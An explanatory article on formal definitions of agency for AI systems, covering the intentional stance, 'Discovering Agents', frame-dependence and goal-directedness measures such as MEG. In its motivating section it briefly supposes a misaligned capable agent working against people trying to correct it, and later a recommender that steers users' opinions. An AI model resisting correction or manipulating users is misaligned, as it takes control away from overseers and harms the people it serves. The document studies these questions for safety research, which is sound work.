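# Formal definitions of agency for AI systems in machine learning research

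## What machine learning researchers have meant by an agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is loosely a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Machine learning researchers apply the word to robots, game-playing programs and language models with access to a web browser, but they disagree about what makes a system an agent. Some treat agency as something a system either has or lacks, others as a matter of degree. Several groups have tried to define it mathematically.

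Three systems make good test cases because intuitions differ about whether they are agents. One is a thermostat, which turns a heater on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it is warm enough.

Another is a game-playing policy with frozen weights. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy to collect more. After training, engineers usually freeze the weights, which are the numerical settings of the neural network that holds the policy, so the program plays without learning further. One example is the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go.

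A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that its outputs become actions. For example, the model writes a search query, ordinary software runs the search, and the results go back to the model as more text to respond to. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) cites an early and modest case, WebGPT, which could to some extent look through online material without a user directing each step.

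### The textbook usages

Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the most popular introductory textbook on AI, define an agent very broadly, as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, such as motors or a screen. They focus on rational agents. Given everything it has perceived so far and whatever knowledge its designers built in, a rational agent picks the action with the best expected score on a performance measure. The designer chooses that measure, and a poor choice can reward unwanted behavior. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner scored on the amount of dirt it collects can get a very high score by dumping the dirt back on the floor and collecting it again.

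A thermostat meets the minimal definition, and so does a pocket calculator, which "perceives" the keys 2 + 2 = and "acts" by displaying 4. Russell and Norvig themselves use the calculator as an example, and remark that viewing it as an agent would hardly help anyone understand it. They describe the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization".

In reinforcement learning the standard account comes from Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's main textbook. They call the learner and decision maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. At each time step t the agent receives a description of the environment's state, S<sub>t</sub>, and chooses an action, A<sub>t</sub>. One step later it receives a reward, R<sub>t+1</sub>, and a new state. The agent's goal is to maximise the expected value of the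 return, a sum of future rewards that usually counts later ones for less:

G<sub>t</sub> = R<sub>t+1</sub> + γR<sub>t+2</sub> + γ²R<sub>t+3</sub> + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s, and the agent learns by changing π.

The modeller sets the boundary between agent and environment by choosing the states, actions and rewards. Sutton and Barto place anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily outside it, so a robot's motors and sensors usually count as part of the environment. A complicated robot may contain several agents, with one agent's high-level decisions forming part of the state that another responds to.

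Both textbooks offer a way to label the parts of a design. An engineer who has written down the states, actions and rewards has already said which part is the agent, so there is nothing left to test. The definitions help much less with a finished system. The frozen Go policy still decides on moves, but it has stopped learning and rewards no longer change it, so it is unclear whether it is still "the learner and decision maker".

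Safety researchers have a practical reason to want a definition of agency. In *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues contrast a misaligned agent, whose goals conflict with human interests, with an asteroid. Both could do enormous harm, but the asteroid will not resist an attempt to redirect it. A capable agent with the wrong goal may work against the people trying to correct it, because many goals are easier to reach with more influence over the world. Such agents might also emerge without anyone designing them. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in the same series, therefore list evaluating whether a particular model is dangerously agentic as one use of a better theory of agency.

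### Dennett's intentional stance

Most of the formal work starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who turned the question into one about prediction. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. On the physical stance, one works from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. On the design stance, one assumes that the system will do what it was designed to do, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. On the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, one might predict that a chess computer will not take a knight because it "knows" that it would then lose a rook.

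Dennett claims that if we can "reliably and voluminously" predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, then it really does have beliefs and desires.

This definition risks counting far too many things as agents. One can describe a rock as wanting to roll downhill, and it does roll downhill. Dennett gives the example of a lectern, which one could credit with believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett replies that the prediction is worthless, because everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The rock example fails for the same reason. As *Grokking the Intentional Stance* points out, the laws of motion, gravitation and friction already predict a sliding rock very precisely,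 and "wanting" adds nothing to them.

But then the verdict seems to depend on who is predicting. A good engineer can follow a thermostat's workings without mentioning beliefs. Robert Nozick, another philosopher, imagined Martians who could predict human beings particle by particle, also without mentioning beliefs. Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with any of countless finger movements, all with the same effect on the market, and only a description in terms of intentions captures what those movements have in common. How well the stance works is an objective fact, even though people may choose whether to adopt it.

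This argument is fairly persuasive about stockbrokers, but less so about simpler things. Dennett finds that the strategy works, at least a little, for clams, apple trees and even lightning. "Going along with the gag", he grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, then observes that the same mechanism, wired to different parts, could regulate the water in a tank. Thermostats and people lie on a continuum, with no marked point where agency begins. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses Dennett's method on AI systems but expects many people to find it too interpretivist, since it seems to make agency depend on the observer. According to *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), researchers have long disagreed about whether thermostats are agents or merely behave as if they were, and the debate over language models echoes that disagreement.

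### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), an early formalisation of Dennett's intentional stance, compares how well two families of explanation predict a system's behaviour, given a record of its inputs and outputs. A "device" explanation gives the mapping from inputs to outputs directly. An "agent" explanation specifies a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score by the standard the system supposedly pursues. It then assumes that the system takes a best available action with probability 1 − ε and, to allow for mistakes, some other action with probability ε.

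Each family then receives a score. M<sub>d</sub> is the probability that the device explanations, averaged with suitable weights, assign to the outputs the system actually produced, and M<sub>g</sub> is the same for the agent explanations. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M<sub>g</sub> / (M<sub>g</sub> + M<sub>d</sub>).

Computing M<sub>g</sub> is the laborious part because, for every candidate goal, one has to work out the best action at each step and check how often the system took it.

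Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent explanations had four possible goals, one per balloon. In the device explanations, the device could react only to the kind of cell in front of the triangle and to the triangle's last move, which still allows about 10<sup>14</sup> deterministic devices. The scores below are negative logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation.

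| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device (92%) |

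The gap of 6.85 for the straight run to the balloon means odds of about 940 to 1. The short rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts the wall-follower's behavior better than any of the four goals does, although an onlooker might well say that the wall-follower "wants to avoid walls".

Orseau and colleagues argue informally about larger systems. They treat the thermostat as a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. They count AlphaGo's move-proposing network as an agent, even if it only reacts to the current board, because describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while describing the goal of winning at Go takes a few words. They do not discuss language-model agents. Applying the method to one would require a list of candidate goals, and "do whatever the user just asked" is a compact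 goal only for an observer who already has a compact way of describing requests.

The paper's subtitle, *A Relative Definition of Agency*, reflects how strongly the definition depends on the observer. For example, the triangle that changed balloons has an agent score of 30.30 when the method allows goals to change midway. Without that allowance, the score is 92.14, and the method overwhelmingly classifies the same path as the work of a device.

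The result also depends on how the explanations are weighted. One natural scheme favours explanations with short descriptions. But a program that contains a planner and a goal is itself an input-output device, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the fixed length of the planner. Penalising computing time as well restores the difference but overcorrects, because the planning in agent explanations is not counted, and everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on goals, for example by counting the length of each goal's description twice. It is hard to see what would determine the size of that penalty, apart from the verdicts one hopes to get. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further and doubts that testing whether behaviour is optimal for some task can separate agents from non-agents, even in principle.

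*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes two more specific objections. The first is that the method fails when a system has only a few possible behaviours, because naming a goal cannot shorten a description that is already as short as it can be. A simple calculation supports this. If a system repeatedly faces the same unchanging situation, can only do A or B, and might have either as its goal, then under the gridworld formulas the device and agent explanations give the same probability to every possible record of its choices. Even if the system chose A a thousand times in a row, the probability that it is an agent would stay at one half.

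Their other objection is that Orseau and colleagues' method uses only what a system actually does, so it may classify something as an agent when its behaviour serves a goal by accident. For example, a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water. The rock would probably be a borderline case, like the thermostat, because "it lies there" is also an excellent device description. The objection is more serious for a system whose complicated behaviour suits a goal in the world as it is but would stay the same if the world were different. The frozen Go policy might be such a system.

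### Causal models and influence diagrams

Kenton and colleagues answer both objections by asking what a system would do if its actions had different effects. Even a simple policy might adapt, while the rock would not. Making that question precise requires a causal model, which is a set of variables with arrows showing which ones directly influence which others. The model predicts what happens when someone changes one of the variables from outside.

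Hammond, Everitt and colleagues give the example of a garden in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*. One variable is whether the sprinkler is on, another is whether the grass turns green, and an arrow runs from the first to the second. The sprinkler is on 30% of the time. The grass always turns green when the sprinkler is on and does so 30% of the time when it is off, so it turns green 51% of the time overall (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3).

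A neighbour who sees green grass should raise the probability that the sprinkler was on from 30% to about 59% (0.3 / 0.51). If the neighbour paints the grass green instead, the probability stays at 30%, because the arrow runs from the sprinkler to the grass. Painting the grass is an intervention, which means it sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. Turning on the sprinkler by hand is also an intervention, and it turns the grass green every time. Predicting which of the two interventions would change the other variable requires knowing the direction of the arrow as well as the 51% and the 59%.

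An influence diagram adds a decision maker by dividing the variables into three kinds. Suppose Mr Jones owns the garden and checks the weather before deciding whether to water. Rain is a chance node, a variable that follows fixed probabilities. The sprinkler is a decision node, which has no fixed probabilities because Mr Jones chooses the policy that governs it. The greenness of the grass is a utility node, the quantity he wants to be high. A dashed arrow from rain to sprinkler shows that he knows whether it is raining when he decides. If either rain or the sprinkler is enough to turn the grass green, one optimal policy is to water whenever it is not raining.

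All of this is relative to a frame, which is MacDermott and colleagues' term for what the variables in a model define. If the sprinkler broke, Mr Jones would have no agency in this diagram, even though he could still walk around his garden, because the diagram has no variable for walking. The term extends naturally to an observer's other choices, such as where to draw a system's boundary and which goals to consider.

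The diagram also shares a weakness with the textbooks, since whoever draws it decides which variable is the decision and which is the utility. Kenton and colleagues object that modellers often assume these labels without much justification. They try to recover the labels from experiments, by changing how the grass responds to water, telling Mr Jones about the change, and seeing whether he changes his policy.

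## The causal definition in "Discovering Agents"

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Mr Jones meets this definition if he would water his lawn less after learning that it had become drought-resistant. The pipe-blocking rock does not meet it. Applying the definition requires changing how the system's actions affect the world, or reliably predicting the result of such a change.

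### Mechanism variables

Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable in a causal model with a mechanism variable, which represents how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. In the garden example, the sprinkler's mechanism variable is Mr Jones's watering policy, and the grass's is the way the grass responds to water. Laying a different type of turf changes the grass's mechanism, while painting the grass green changes only its colour.

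Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms are independent. For example, the physical law that links altitude to air temperature is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Kenton and colleagues drop this assumption and allow arrows between mechanism variables. An arrow from the grass's mechanism to the watering policy means that new turf would change the policy. This arrow runs opposite to the one from the sprinkler to the grass, because the consequences of watering influence the decision to water.

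The system must also be able to learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine a game that repeats many times, in which a player can learn only from earlier rounds. An intervention on a mechanism variable changes every round, so the player can learn about it and adapt, whereas an intervention on an ordinary variable changes only one round, after the learning has finished, so the player cannot prepare for it.

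### The mouse on the ice

The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. The mouse ends up where it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Getting the cheese is worth 1 to the mouse, and missing it is worth 0.

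If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese in two ways. It can land on the right when the cheese is there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or slip to the left when the cheese happens to be on the left (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). Together these make 0.70. Choosing left succeeds with probability 0.30. Changing either number far enough reverses the best choice:

| Chance of landing where it chose (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left | Best choice |
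|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

The advantage of right over left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which changes sign whenever p or q crosses one half. If an experimenter only lowered q from 0.9 to 0.6, right would still be the best choice, and a perfectly adaptable mouse would behave the same as one that always goes right. To tell them apart, the experiment has to include changes large enough to alter which choice is best.

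If a mouse switches sides when a change in the slipperiness of the ice or the distribution of the cheese makes the other side better, the causal graph has an arrow from each of these two variables to the mouse's policy.

### Separating ends from means

Both arrows show that the mouse adapts, but presumably it wants the cheese and cares about its position only as a way of getting it. An experimenter can check this by making the cheese equally easy to get from either square. The mouse then has no reason to care where it lands, so making the ice more slippery no longer changes its policy.

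Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so there is nothing to cut, and the arrow from the cheese distribution survives. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow like this a terminal edge. More exactly, an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

1. V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has removed W's effects on other variables.
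2. V's mechanism stops responding once the experimenter has removed V's own effects.

The second condition excludes things that change for no purpose. If the mouse's choice did not affect where the mouse landed, the mouse would have no reason to adapt its choice to the cheese.

Two algorithms apply these tests. The first takes each ordered pair of variables, including mechanism variables, and varies the first variable while holding all those outside the pair fixed. If the second variable changes, the algorithm draws an arrow to it from the first. The mouse's model has three ordinary variables and three mechanism variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs. For each pair, the algorithm may have to try every combination of settings for the other four variables. After testing all the pairs, it runs the cutting experiments to find the terminal edges.

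The second algorithm uses the terminal edges to label the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge starts from its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal edges belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, this gives one agent, whose decision is whether to go left or right and whose utility is getting the cheese. If there are no terminal edges, the model contains no agents.

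These experiments can expose influence that an ordinary influence diagram does not show. Everitt and other researchers had earlier proposed a content recommender that would try to maximise clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions. They hoped the recommender would then have no incentive to change those opinions. But engineers commonly build such user models from past click data. If people began to react differently to recommended content, the data would change, which would change the predictions and then the recommender's policy. The recommender would therefore adapt to how its recommendations influence people, which Kenton and colleagues treat as a sign that it influences them in a goal-directed way.

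The click-prediction rule also changes when people's reactions change, but only because engineers fitted it to data. It would change even if nothing depended on its predictions, so it fails the second condition and does not count as a decision.

### Thermostats, frozen policies and language models

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. Because the thermostat does not adapt, Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is not an agent. But its designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

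"Discovering Agents" also concludes that a trained policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent by itself, although the policy and its training process together are. If the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, the frozen network would keep proposing the same moves, while retraining under the new rules would produce a network that plays for less territory.

A frozen policy can look more adaptable than it is. Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and its frozen policy is always to step towards it. If the cheese were moved, the mouse would still step towards it. But if the ice changed so that p was 0.25, the mouse would keep stepping towards the cheese and get it only 25% of the time, when stepping away would get it 75% of the time.

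Including the creation process has the awkward consequence that a hammer together with its designers is also an agent. Kenton and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Replying to comments on their forum post about the paper, one of them suggested a separate category of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify, because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

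The paper's reasons for counting humans as agents also seem to apply to some language models, though the paper does not discuss them. Humans usually adapt when they learn that their actions have different consequences, and it is easy to tell them so in ordinary language. The same is true of a capable language-model agent. Suppose it plans to free up disk space by moving old files to a second drive. The user mentions that the second drive erases itself every night, and the model decides to compress the files instead. It has changed its plan, without being retrained, because it learned that moving the files would have different consequences.

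One could object that the model's weights are just as frozen as the Go network's. If its policy is the complete mapping from possible texts to responses, that mapping never changed, and the user's remark was just another input, like a new position on the board. But by the same reasoning, people would seem not to be agents either, because one could also describe a person as following a single fixed mapping from everything they might experience to everything they might do. Unlike the model, the Go network also has no input through which anyone could tell it about a new rule.

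On balance, a language-model agent that reliably changes its plans in this way seems to meet the definition, at least for the outcomes it adapts for. Similarly, MacDermott and colleagues use Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, experience, planning and learning from others, and say that language models probably belong in the last and highest group, partly because users can teach them things in the prompt.

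The second condition for a terminal edge is harder to check. The experimenter would have to tell the model that its actions will have no effect on the files, then see whether the news about the second drive still changes its plan. A model might well choose compression anyway because that is the sensible answer, as a conscientious person might.

### One agent or two

The number of agents can depend on how much detail the model includes. In a common reinforcement learning design called actor-critic, one component, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. "Discovering Agents" models the actor's only goal as choosing the action that the critic scores highest, and the critic's only goal as accuracy. The critic's utility is therefore −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward and Y is the critic's prediction for the chosen action.

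Suppose an experimenter changes how actions affect the world while holding the critic's policy fixed. The actor behaves as before, because it only follows the critic's scores. If the experimenter holds the actor's policy fixed instead, the critic changes its predictions. The algorithms therefore find two agents with different utilities. But if the model includes only the action, the resulting state and the reward, the algorithms find a single agent that chooses actions to get reward.

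The difference matters for safety analysis. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out that one could reasonably draw the detailed version with the critic as the only agent. Standard analysis of that diagram would conclude that the system is not trying to influence the state of the world or its reward, although in any practical sense it is. The algorithms rule out this diagram because they also label the actor's choice as a decision. In the forum comments, Kenton expected that simplifying a model would usually preserve the conclusion about whether it contains any agency, but not the number of agents.

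### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, their algorithms recover the correct diagram, with every decision, utility and agent labelled. Two of the assumptions are especially demanding. The first is that every agent responds optimally to every intervention, in every situation it might face. The second is that experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like, and that the agents know about these changes. This is feasible in a small simulation, but much less so for a company or a language model with millions of users.

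The theorem also assumes that only decisions have terminal edges pointing to their mechanisms, which means that nothing else can pass the test. It therefore provides no evidence about how often a non-agent would pass in practice, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms may produce false positives under weaker conditions.

The remaining assumptions cover how agents break ties and how decisions and utilities connect. The paper gives two examples in which these connections lead the algorithm to misidentify the agents. In one, a robot helps a human with the same utility, but only the human knows exactly what the human prefers. The algorithm merges them into a single agent. In the other, an agent can affect its own utility only by changing how a second agent behaves. The algorithm labels the first agent's decision as a chance variable and so misses that agent. This gap is worrying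 because threats and promises also work by changing what others do.

"Discovering Agents" does not claim to provide a practical agent detector. In the comments, one author wrote that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment. In this view, the experiment is useful because someone could run it in principle, which clarifies what people mean when they call something an agent.

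### The line between mechanisms and ordinary variables

In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' post, Roman Leventov argues that the line between mechanism variables and ordinary variables is arbitrary. Leventov also objects to the assumption that a policy stays fixed within a round, because people can change their policy after a single event, and others who know this will take it into account.

Ryan Carey raised a related problem in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' post. Applying the definition to a physical system requires first knowing what counts as a policy, and whether a spinal reflex does, for example. One of the post's authors replied that a reflex reflects a "decision" by evolution, much as a thermostat reflects the decisions of its designers. The author also pointed to an appendix that uses the structure of a repeated game to determine what belongs to the mechanism. In that game,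 a program repeatedly chooses between slot machines, and its policy in the second round depends on what it won in the first. Whatever carries over from round to round and shapes later choices is part of the mechanism.

This works well when there are clear rounds, as in the slot machine example. It is less helpful for a language-model agent working on one long task, because a round could be the whole task, a single message or a single word. If the whole task is one round, the remark about the second drive is an ordinary event within it and the policy has not changed, but if each message starts a new round, the policy has changed.

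*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with "Discovering Agents", accepts much of this criticism. It says that what makes a variable a mechanism was "left undefined", and describes a mouse example with the same causal structure as the original but no variables labelled as mechanisms. The algorithm finds an agent in the labelled version and none in the unlabelled one, although they are essentially the same causal model.

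### Does agency depend on the frame?

Kenton and colleagues concede that whether a variable counts as a decision or a utility depends on which other variables the modeller includes. In their example, a designer's blueprint determines how a thermometer turns out, which determines whether its readings are correct. If the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the readings is a utility. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. Without the correctness of the readings, the thermometer becomes the utility. Kenton and colleagues find all three descriptions reasonable.

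Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, had complained that the field has no standard mathematical model of an agent, and listed Kenton and colleagues' paper among the work to build on. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, take the point about frames much further. One of them, Jonathan Richens, is also an author of "Discovering Agents". They argue that any measurement of agency depends on a frame, and they make the case for each of four conditions that they adapt from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009):

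- An agent has a boundary. A person holding a stick could end at the hand or at the tip of the stick, depending on what they are doing with it.
- An agent is the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings is, and a wall falling under a wrecking ball is not. Abel and colleagues rely here on Kenton and colleagues' concession that the answer depends on the choice of variables.
- An agent has a goal. Any behaviour fits some goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, so one needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from empty ones.
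- An agent adapts to what it experiences. A policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

The last condition is exactly the point on which the frozen Go policy and the language-model agent are hard to classify.

Abel and colleagues call their argument "purely philosophical" and offer neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof. The argument about boundaries is the least convincing. Moving the boundary changes the system in question, and different systems can have different properties. There is no contradiction if a thermostat can fail Kenton and colleagues' test while the thermostat and its designers together pass it. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their case does not rest on boundaries alone.

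The other three conditions show that two observers can reach different verdicts on the same system, but not that their frames are equally good. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, yet a measurement of speed within a given frame can be wrong, and some frames are far more useful than others. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but also suggest that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour. By that standard, one can reject their example of a rock whose goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock, because the goal predicts nothing new.

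*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The comparison with speed suggests that this does not follow. According to *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), how a system and its environment behave is a physical matter that experiments can test, but the observer supplies the goal, and another observer might attribute different goals and beliefs to the same system.

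Some later formal work builds the observer's choices into the definition. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) starts with a boundary the observer specifies, then uses interventions to measure how strongly each side influences the other. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agents relative to a chosen level of description and time horizon, and compares systems only when those choices match.

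## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

The test in "Discovering Agents" depends on hand-labelled mechanism variables and gives only a yes or a no. MacDermott and colleagues replaced it with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a quantity that does not need those labels. In the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance, an observer proposes a goal, and MEG measures how much better the observer can predict the system's behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

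### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Predicting a system's behaviour requires knowing how competent it is as well as what its goal is. A mouse that wants cheese might reach it every time or only slightly more often than chance. MEG therefore makes a prediction for each possible level of success, using the most random policy that achieves that level. This avoids adding assumptions about the mouse beyond its goal and success rate.

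For a single decision d in a situation s, these policies have the form

π<sub>β</sub>(d | s) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of d in s).

The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. A negative β favours the worst actions. MEG uses whichever β best predicts the system's actual policy π:

MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>β</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[ Σ ( log π<sub>β</sub>(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

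The sum runs over the system's decisions, n is the number of options at each one, and E<sub>π</sub> is an average over what the system actually does. The term log(1/n) is the score of a random guess.

Suppose the cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and a mouse that can see it moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the mouse an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese, and its average score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess scores log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, while a mouse that moves at random has an MEG of 0.

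A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because a large negative β predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. They also offer a version that gives a negative score to any system that does worse than chance.

The highest possible score grows with the size of the problem. It is 0.69 for one choice between two options and 6.93 for ten such choices. This makes sense if the score measures evidence, since a longer problem gives the observer more of it. But it also means that raw scores from different problems are not directly comparable.

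When the observer does not know the goal, the method can search a set of candidate utilities and report the highest score. If a system's decisions affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, the system is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's outcome as towards next week's, so the search can leave out utilities over next week's outcome.

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions on a small simulated grid with a cliff along one edge, where wind sometimes blew the player towards the cliff. The player gained 10 points for reaching the goal, lost 10 for each cliff square, and lost 1 for every other square.

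| Policy | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best goal the search found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal one square long | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal four squares long | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random move 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random move 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random move 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Enlarging the goal halved the first score, because many policies can reach an easy goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the player was aiming for it. The second score stayed high because the player always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better. In the first row, the search did not find the actual reward, which would have scored higher than the goal it found.

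The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 is surprisingly large for a player that still makes the best move at least 90% of the time. This is probably because MEG uses a model in which serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, while this player was as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. A system that pursues the goal fairly well can therefore get a low score if its mistakes don't follow the model's pattern.

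### What MEG implies for the test systems

MacDermott and colleagues do not apply MEG to thermostats or Go programs, but we can roughly estimate the results. Suppose the proposed goal is to keep the room near the set temperature, and the thermostat can turn the heater on or off. It always makes the better choice, so it gets the maximum of 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. If it decides once a minute, its total could approach 1,000 in a day, far above anything in the cliff experiment.

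If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat always makes the worse choice but still gets a standard MEG score of 0.69. The version that allows negative scores would give −0.69. "Discovering Agents" bases its verdict on the thermostat's failure to adapt, which standard MEG does not detect.

The frozen Go policy would also score well, because the hypothesis that it is trying to win predicts its moves much better than chance. Freezing the weights does not affect MEG, which depends only on how the policy behaves. Reversing the rules so that the loser wins would not lower the score either, provided the opponent kept playing the same way, because the same moves would now reliably lose.

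A language-model agent's measured goal-directedness depends heavily on which outcome the observer measures. Any deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed towards producing its own outputs, so MacDermott and colleagues warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. An outcome such as whether the user's files survive would be more informative. The candidate goals would also have to depend on the user's instructions, since the model may protect files for one user and delete them for another.

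Measuring MEG also requires the experimenter to be able to run other policies in the same environment, and the calculation may be infeasible for large problems. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring MEG under interventions like those in "Discovering Agents". This might separate goals that predict behaviour in many settings from goals that fit only one.

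### How far a model uses its abilities

A system can get a low MEG score because it lacks ability, however hard it tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by asking how far a model uses the abilities it has to pursue the goal in its instructions. Their measure is

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (full-capability performance − random performance).

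Suppose a model has to choose two blocks and stack them into the tallest possible tower. Choosing at random would give an average height of 15 cm, and making full use of the model's ability to measure blocks would give 18 cm. If the model averages 17 cm, its goal-directedness score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.67. A less able model that averages 16 cm, the most its ability allows, scores 1 even though its towers are shorter.

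The hard part is estimating what a model could do at full capability. Everitt and colleagues used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall, with measurements that were typically off by about 10%. A model could measure a block any number of times and average the results. In separate runs, the researchers asked each model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations to calculate how tall the model's towers would be if it estimated heights equally well during the main task.

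Everitt and colleagues used similar methods for three other tasks. In one, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, it also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions were replaced with random ones and irrelevant Wikipedia text appeared 20% of the time. The last task added the noisy measurements. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task at each of three sizes (3, 4 and 5 blocks).

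Most models did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to measure blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough that it could be noise. In a forum post titled *GDM paper*, Thomas Kwa put both models above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. He argued that the test was therefore mostly saturated and could not show whether later models are more goal-directed.

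Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but built poor towers anyway. The extra text in a longer task does not seem to be the main cause. Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation than when the models had to manage the whole task themselves.

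The ranking of the models was similar across all four tasks and, except for the Gemini models, roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This is some evidence that the score reflects a general trait of a model, at least when the tasks involve blocks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, and telling it that its answer did not matter made it perform worse.

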